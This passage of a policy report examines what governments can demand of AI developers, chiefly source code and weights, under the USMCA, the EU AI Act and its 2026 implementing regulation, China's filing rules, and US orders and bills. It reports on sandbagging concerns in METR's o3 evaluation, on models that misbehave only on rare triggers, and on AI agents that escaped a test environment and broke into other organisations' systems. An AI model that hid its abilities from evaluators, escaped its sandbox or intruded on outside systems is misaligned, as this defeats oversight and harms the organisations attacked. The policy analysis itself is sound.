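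The brief also questions whether the clauses serve their original purpose, since governments that force companies to disclose technology have tended not to sign them. That is a weaker reason to have no clause at all, because a government that has never demanded source code may later want to.

Industry groups say the exceptions are enough. CCIA calls the USMCA's rules "sufficiently flexible" and says there is no credible evidence that they would constrain reasonable laws in the United States. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes the protection of source code and algorithms as one of the digital chapter's most important commitments. CCIA's claim about evidence covers only American law, however. In Europe, trade commitments led the Commission to narrow, but not remove, regulators' access to source code in its draft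 AI Act.

One of Irion's own examples partly supports the industry's side. Researchers first noticed the problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars by measuring their exhaust on the road, without seeing any code. Academics who studied the engine software later found the code that made the cars cheat on emissions tests. An exception for specific investigations lets a regulator demand code after outside tests raise a suspicion. It works less well for a model that misbehaves only when it meets a rare trigger that outside tests miss, because the regulator may never find a reason to investigate.

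The argument has moved to whether the USMCA should mention weights. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* (2025) opposed CCIA's proposed annex, arguing that auditors may need weights to check safety claims and find dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. In a letter of 22 July 2026, Representative Jan Schakowsky and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the USTR to reject any such expansion and remove the existing clause (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They described the proposal as a ban on asking how weights operate. CCIA's text is narrower and refers only to mandatory disclosure of the weights themselves, so a government could still require evaluation reports. Whether it could require white-box access on the developer's premises would depend on the meaning of "disclosure".

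At the USMCA's first joint review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend the agreement in its current form. This led to annual reviews but left the digital chapter in force. By mid-October none of the three governments had published a proposal on weights, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), kept by a trade-compliance association. The tracker lists a side letter on source code and weights as one possible outcome. Canada has consulted the public on labelling AI-generated content, tracking serious incidents and monitoring AI agents. It could probably do the first two without asking developers for source code or weights.

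## What can the European Union require from a model provider?

The European Union has no source-code clause with the United States, so the main limits on what its officials can ask of American AI developers come from its own AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, direct powers over any "provider", its term for a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU.

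The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

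The Commission chooses which providers to investigate, and a provider that refuses access to its model risks a fine and possibly exclusion from the market. The Act does not require every developer to give officials access to its model before selling it.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The procedure usually starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission request the technical documents that providers must already keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

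Article 92 covers evaluations, in which officials or experts they appoint examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first requesting documents. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, typically triggers this second kind of evaluation. On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

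To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access to it through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and a deadline. The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand about the company's tests and safeguards.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so without access to the model it may lack the evidence for such an order. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding.

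When asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The provider of a hosted model can comply with a recall by cutting off its European customers, but a recall can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Article 101 allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a turnover of about $403 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases, it could fine Google up to about $12 billion in 2026. The actual fine would depend on how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice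 could cancel, reduce or increase it.

The maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for breaking the safety duties, so a company that expected an evaluation to go badly might prefer to refuse it and pay the fine. The threat of having the model withdrawn from the market makes refusal less attractive, because a company that had not let officials examine its model would struggle to argue that it was safe enough to stay on sale.

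### A narrower power over high-risk systems

Article 74 contains a separate power to obtain the source code of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. National market-surveillance authorities normally exercise this power. They can demand the code only if they need it to check whether a system complies, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have failed to settle the question.

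Article 92 does not require officials to exhaust other kinds of testing before they ask for a general-purpose model's source code. The law therefore protects a hiring program's code better than a frontier model's. One possible justification is that a frontier model can do harm on a larger scale. Another is that the Commission is a single body and can apply one policy on secrecy, unlike 27 sets of national authorities.

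The duties that officials would check do not apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027. By then, the AI Office will hold both powers over some companies. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 made the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

### What the 2026 regulation adds

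The AI Act left the details of access to a later regulation. The European Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission adopted the final text, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August.

Under Article 2, a decision on access may cover the API, the source code, the weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also cover the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum standards for how quickly the model responds and how many requests it handles. Those standards make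 sense mainly for a model running on the provider's own machines, so the drafters probably expected many evaluations to take place there.

The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging, which automatically records what officials do with the model. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case.

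Responses to the draft led to several changes. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft at length, so the two versions can be compared.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | No explicit test | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, with the added words "not limited to" |
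| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Experts' ties to providers | Commission checks contracts from the previous 12 months | Commission checks at least 12 months; experts must declare their interests |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route | Provider may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
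| Length of the answer | 50 pages, plus annexes | 50 pages, plus annexes |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By formal decision, on grounds the text does not fully list |
| Keeping a model off the market before a case opens | Allowed | Allowed |

Most of the concessions to industry are procedural. The Commission kept every kind of access that the draft listed, and the words "not limited to" make the list more clearly open-ended than before.

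The Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine. The period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step in the investigation, such as requesting documents or access, but normally ends after ten years. A provider could therefore wait a long time to learn whether an evaluation will lead to a penalty.

### Does the Commission need the weights?

BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to remove weights from the list. It argued that Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights, so the regulation went beyond the law it implements. But BSA also called the article's wording "deliberately open-ended", which weakens this argument. Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are the part of the software most people would call the model. The legal objection is stronger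 for hosting infrastructure, which may belong to a cloud company that has no duties under this part of the Act. BSA asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to equipment the provider controls, but the final text contains no such limit.

BSA also argued that officials don't need the weights. It pointed to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed. Under the code, companies can let outside evaluators work through an API, on the company's premises or on secure hardware, without giving them the weights. CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of the technology association CCIA, wanted the regulation to make API access the preferred method and anything deeper a last resort. But the code describes how companies should work with evaluators under normal conditions. When the Commission is investigating a company that it suspects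 of misleading its officials, it has good reason not to let that company decide what the evaluators see.

Uuk (2026) made the opposite case in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Uuk argued that testing through an API misses some systemic risks, and cited METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have hidden an ability by deliberately doing badly. According to Uuk, METR could not have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning.

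This example supports giving evaluators deeper access, but it does not show that they need a copy of the model. OpenAI could have shown METR the model's reasoning while keeping the weights on its own servers. BSA likewise accepted "secure execution environments", in which evaluators can examine a model on hardware the developer controls. The two sides therefore disagree more about who holds the weights than about what evaluators may examine. The regulation is unclear on who holds them, because "access to model weights" could mean a supervised session at the company or a copy sent to EU regulators.

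CCIA Europe and BSA also wanted the regulation to limit access to what an evaluation strictly needs. The final test is whether access is "appropriate", which sounds weaker, but Article 78 of the AI Act already requires officials to request only strictly necessary data, and all EU measures must be proportionate. If the Commission demanded a copy of the weights when a session on the provider's premises would be enough, the provider could challenge the demand in court on both grounds.

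A court challenge would not automatically suspend the demand, and a judgment could not undo the disclosure once the Commission had a copy. PPC Land reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had complained that a provider had no way to contest the conditions of access before complying. The final regulation does not add one. The provider can ask the court to suspend the decision while the case is pending, but would normally have to show an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. That would be easier for a company ordered to hand over its weights than for one ordered to open an API account.

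### Would other governments copy the power?

BSA warned that forcing companies to give access to weights would encourage similar demands from governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law. But such governments don't need a European example, since Russia and China demanded source code long before the AI Act. The more realistic danger is that the EU would find it harder to object to these demands. A government could copy the list in Article 2 almost word for word without adopting the confidentiality rules or the independent courts that constrain the Commission. The EU therefore has a reason to write down strict conditions for holding weights, because a government that copied the list without them would have a weaker claim to be following the EU.

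### Employee access, logging and interim bans

Both industry groups objected to giving the Commission every level of access that employees have. AI & Partners pointed out that the standard would vary from company to company. A developer that lets hundreds of engineers download the weights would have to give officials more access than a developer that keeps them on locked machines. The final wording removes this difference by making employee access only an example of what the Commission can request. The rule is now more even, but it also lacks a limit that employee access could have served as.

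BSA feared that the power to "modify" a system's state would let officials change a live service, and asked that they be allowed only to inspect the state. But a ban on modification would rule out some white-box tests, which change a model's activations. The final text refers to the system state "during interaction with the model", which suggests a test session. It would be clearer if it limited changes to a separate copy running on the provider's equipment.

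The two sides disagree most about the rule on logging. CCIA Europe argued that a provider needs logs to detect intruders, and that switching them off could breach its duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to keep the model secure. BSA added that without logs a provider could not check whether officials had used their access only for the evaluation. Uuk supported the rule because a company that could watch the tests might adjust the model to do well in them.

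Both concerns are reasonable. If weights leaked after an evaluation without logs, neither the company nor the Commission could easily show whether the evaluators were responsible. But a complete record of officials' questions would show the company what the officials suspected. BSA suggested that both sides agree in advance on what to record. The regulation allows this, since the Commission may have logging disabled only "to the extent necessary". It does not require the Commission to keep its own log.

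CCIA Europe's strongest legal objection was to the interim bans. The AI Act lets the Commission write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine, and CCIA Europe argued that a power to stop sales goes beyond that. It also wanted the provider to have a hearing before any ban. Uuk replied that the Commission must be able to act fast because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly through all the products built on it. This is a good argument for having the power, but it does not show that the Commission could create it in an implementing regulation. The Commission can point to Article 93, which already lets it restrict a model, but only a court can decide whether that is enough.

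Uuk also wanted interim measures to be available after a formal case has opened, but the final text mentions only the period before. BSA asked for an oral hearing for accused providers, and Uuk asked for a duty to publish summaries of evaluations, but the final text includes neither. It also doesn't explicitly mention access to versions of a model without safeguards, which Uuk had requested, though the open-ended list in Article 2 probably covers them.

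Some responses came from groups other than AI companies and their critics. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) called the draft well structured. Insurers and pension funds increasingly use general-purpose models, so the association's members have an interest in having those models checked.

### How would the Commission protect a copy?

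The strongest safeguards are in the AI Act itself. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code, and to take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures. They must also delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation ignored these security duties, and asked for a rule that outside experts delete what they received. The final version addresses both points by expressly extending the duties to those experts.

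Experts must also promise confidentiality and maintain security procedures for as long as they work for the Commission. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have such procedures or access to them, but the text does not expressly forbid appointing someone who has neither. CCIA Europe had wanted a firm requirement. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to keep information safe, but the information may already have leaked by then.

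The regulation contains no rules on storing weights. It does not specify where the Commission would keep a copy, whether the machine holding it could connect to the internet, how many people could use that machine or who would inspect its security beforehand. It also does not require the Commission to tell the provider about a breach or to prove that it has deleted the files. A separate 2023 EU regulation sets cybersecurity rules for all EU institutions, but it covers their computer systems in general and was not written for files that foreign intelligence services would try hard to steal.

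Some provisions written for documents would work poorly for weights. Article 14 requires companies to send documents "or any other information" to the Commission digitally, and allows delivery by hand only in exceptional circumstances. Read literally, it would require a provider to send its weights over a network, even when an encrypted drive carried by courier might be safer. Article 9, the regulation's main confidentiality rule, covers information gathered for a formal case. The Commission can evaluate a model before opening a case, and until it opens one, the provider has to rely on Article 78 for confidentiality.

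Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information, with no exception for weights, with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to adequate secrecy. The Commission may never intend to share weights, but a developer deciding whether to comply would want a written assurance that it won't.

The Commission can fill most of these gaps without changing the law, because each access decision must specify the technical means and conditions. It could order a test inside the developer's building without taking a copy of the model. But providers cannot know which approach it will take until it issues a decision, and a later decision could set looser conditions than the first.

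### What has the AI Office done so far?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The requests also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients, but *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog, put their number at more than 30.

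OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests about these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed since.

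By early December 2026, there were no public reports that the Commission had fined a provider or formally ordered one to give access to a model under Article 92. Its negotiations with Anthropic over Claude Mythos did not amount to such an order. In an open letter, three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

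One reason for caution may be that the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had escaped from a test environment, so it was unclear whether the Act applied, according to a *New York Times* analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission therefore has a much stronger case for access to a model once it is on sale in Europe than while the developer is still testing it, although evaluating it before release could prevent more harm.

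The other constraint is staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If more than 30 providers received requests in August, the unit had roughly one person for each. McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but the *New York Times* counted only about 40 in its AI safety unit in late September, so the new staff had either not arrived or gone mostly to other work. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

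Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The report came from the think tank Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter. The Office can also draw on its 60-member scientific panel and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it appointed to advise on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. With so few staff of its own, the Office would probably rely on outside experts for much of a difficult evaluation. The weights might then be no more secure than the laboratory where those experts work.

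## What do China, the United States and other governments require?

China requires companies to satisfy officials before the public can use their models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission examine models it has concerns about, and the United States relies mainly on formally voluntary arrangements.

### China's filing rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company uses only for research or internally. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, treats most public chatbots as such services.

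The algorithm filing is the lighter procedure. The CAC introduced it in March 2022, with a registry for the systems that choose what people see in news feeds and shopping apps. A company files within ten working days of launching its service, describing the algorithm's type and use and attaching a security self-assessment. The CAC publishes a short summary.

The developer must complete the model filing before launch. It sends its papers to the CAC's provincial office, which checks them and passes them to headquarters. The papers typically include a security self-assessment, the sources of the training data, the rules for labelling it, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also get access to the model to test its answers themselves. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba and several start-ups, and that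 many of the questions concerned political subjects and Xi Jinping.

Under February 2024 guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a company doing the self-assessment draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. People must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data. A national standard replaced the guidance in November 2025. The risks range from subversion to discrimination and theft of trade secrets, so the review focuses much more on what a model says than on whether it could break into a power grid.

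None of these rules expressly requires source code or weights. In practice, companies provide documents and let officials query the model. But Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection and to give "necessary" technical and data support. An official could interpret that to include code or weights. The same article requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but it doesn't specify how they should store a model. Developers have already published the weights of many Chinese models, so officials have little need to demand them.

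A developer that refuses to file cannot lawfully launch a public service, and the CAC can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that the registration process has become a licensing regime with a state veto. That is a fair description of its effect, although the CAC had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on an accepted model needs only a simpler local registration.

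The system has provided little evidence of what China would ask of an American frontier developer, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China. A foreign company can avoid a dispute over its own model by using a Chinese one, which also supports China's industrial policy without transferring technology.

### American testing agreements and the June order

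No federal law requires developers to show the US government a model before release. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but this doesn't give officials access to the models.

Federal testing began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with a Commerce Department institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, and that officials were not blocking releases.

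Meta was not among the companies named, but on 24 June Moon (2026) reported in *US Government Reportedly Urging Meta To Share Its AI Models* that the US government was asking Meta to submit models for review. Testing before release matters most for a company that publishes weights, as Meta often has.

CAISI has no authorizing law of its own and can only request access. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to change that, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

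President Trump created a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not be covered. Developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered, unlike in the EU, where they know the threshold in advance.

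A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer works with the government to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first. The order requires protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, but it doesn't specify whether access means an API account, a version without safeguards or a copy of the weights. It sets no penalty for developers that refuse. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance", meaning approval before release.

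### The framework nobody outside can read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would see it.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the method for identifying covered models, and argues that the framework itself appears to be unclassified because officials had already shared it with private companies. The group also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was using.

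On 30 October the US government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those grounds in the documents it reviewed.

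The government's index of the withheld records shows that the framework is only seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, almost all emails, identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government pointed to only one record for its legal authority, a draft executive order from May.

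There is a good case for keeping the partner list secret, because attackers could use it to learn which organisations have access to a powerful hacking tool. The case for keeping the access rules secret is weaker. If companies may not discuss the rules, they can't compare their treatment with their competitors', and outsiders can't tell whether the government is asking for an account or for the model itself.

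In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Axios had also found it unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

### How voluntary is it?

The White House says that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part by choice. An official gave this position to CNBC, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The text of the order supports it. Just Security, a legal publication, adds that the president could not lawfully have made a permit compulsory without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

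Protect Democracy reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved the model. CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit approval for their lists of early users.

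The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner directs technology policy, says the result is effectively licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

The legal and practical arguments are compatible. Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, not the Commerce Department's separate power over exports. A developer can refuse early access without breaking the order, but it cannot be confident that officials won't then interfere with its launch. The evidence of pressure is still thin. It consists mainly of one directive and one request, and both restrictions ended within weeks. Anthropic's case also involved a real security concern, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But one forced withdrawal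 may be enough to make other companies cooperate.

Both the Center and the James Madison Institute worry that a president could use this leverage to influence models' output. The Center says this is easy to imagine, but neither group cites a case of it happening. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

American companies face most of the pressure. The framework leaves out open models, according to an Axios report cited by Protect Democracy, so a Chinese developer that publishes its weights can reach American users without a review. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat the leading American models on at least one independent benchmark, The Next Web reported. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. The United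 States, as a host government, therefore asks very little of the developers of some of the foreign models it has most reason to inspect.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order has laid the basis for a compulsory system because the government now has its own test of when a model becomes dangerous. Congress would have to make the system compulsory.

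### Would Congress compel disclosure?

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would go further than the EU's rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over, on request, any materials the programme needs, which may include the code, training data and weights.

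The bill would bar anyone from releasing a covered system without complying. Each day of violation would cost at least $1 million, with no maximum, so a year of refusal would cost at least $365 million. The duty applies to any developer that has begun training a system for commercial use, so the department could ask for weights long before launch. It also applies to systems that developers release for download, which the White House framework leaves out.

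The bill has no rules on where the Energy Department would keep the weights, who could use them or when they would be deleted. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has more experience with dangerous secrets than most ministries. But the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill has no provision for what would then happen to the copies.

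The bill would also be awkward for American trade policy. The United States has made its ART partners promise not to demand such disclosures, and it has assured Taiwan that it has no such measures itself. That assurance would be hard to maintain if the bill became law. Under the USMCA, the United States would have to argue that each request for a Canadian developer's code was a "specific" examination.

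The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's legislation tracker (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted in July, relies more on private inspectors. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also be assessed by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These organisations would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The department would receive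 their reports and write rules to protect trade secrets. The government would therefore get expert findings without having to hold the model, but the quality of those findings would be limited by the access the experts received.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). A power to block models would pressure developers to disclose even if the law never mentioned weights, because a company would find it hard to rebut a safety concern without showing officials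 the model.

### Britain, South Korea and Vietnam

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It has no legal power to demand access, and developers that refuse can still sell in Britain. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most leading developers had not yet let the institute test models before release, despite promises at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers get expert testing under such agreements and decide how much the testers see.

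South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the science ministry modest powers of compulsion. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand materials and send officials to inspect records at the company's premises. The law does not mention weights or source code. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a large foreign developer would comply mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

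Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to assess whether the systems comply before putting them into use. Providers must explain to the authorities what a system is for and how it works in general terms, but the law exempts them from revealing source code, detailed algorithms or parameter sets, which include weights. This is a rare case of a government setting such a limit in its own law rather than through a trade agreement.

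The table compares these rules with the EU's.

| Government | What the developer discloses | To whom | When | Does the text expressly let officials request code or weights? | Does refusal close the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Self-assessment, data sources, keyword lists, test questions; access to query the model | CAC | Before launch; inspections later | No, but "necessary" technical support is open-ended | Yes, for public services |
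| European Union | Documents; access to the model if the Commission requests it | European Commission | Mainly once the model is on sale | Yes, both | Possibly, after a formal decision; fines also apply |
| United States, current | Early access under the order or a CAISI agreement | Agencies named in an unpublished framework; CAISI | Before launch | No in the order; the framework is secret | Not by law, but Commerce has restricted a model by other means |
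| United States, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any materials the testing programme needs | Energy Department | On request, including before launch | Yes, both | Yes; at least $1 million a day |
| United Kingdom | Whatever the developer agrees to | AI Security Institute | Often before launch | No legal demand | No |
| South Korea | Results of risk management; records if the ministry investigates | Science ministry | During development and use | No | Not automatically; small fines and orders to correct violations |
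| Vietnam | Compliance assessment and a general explanation of high-risk systems | National authorities | Before use; explanations on request | No, it exempts them | A high-risk system cannot lawfully operate without the assessment |

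## What happens when the home government forbids what the host government wants?

A developer can obey a host government's access rule only if its home government lets it. In early June 2026, the European Union was close to getting access to Claude Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreigner use the newest version.

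### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, selected companies and agencies that used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. No EU institution belonged to the group. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU would make sure it got access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

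That month 30 members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to have the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried. He told the May hearing that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with weaker models.

Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source at the agency who said nothing was confirmed.

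On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Commerce Secretary Lutnick issued his order three days later, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

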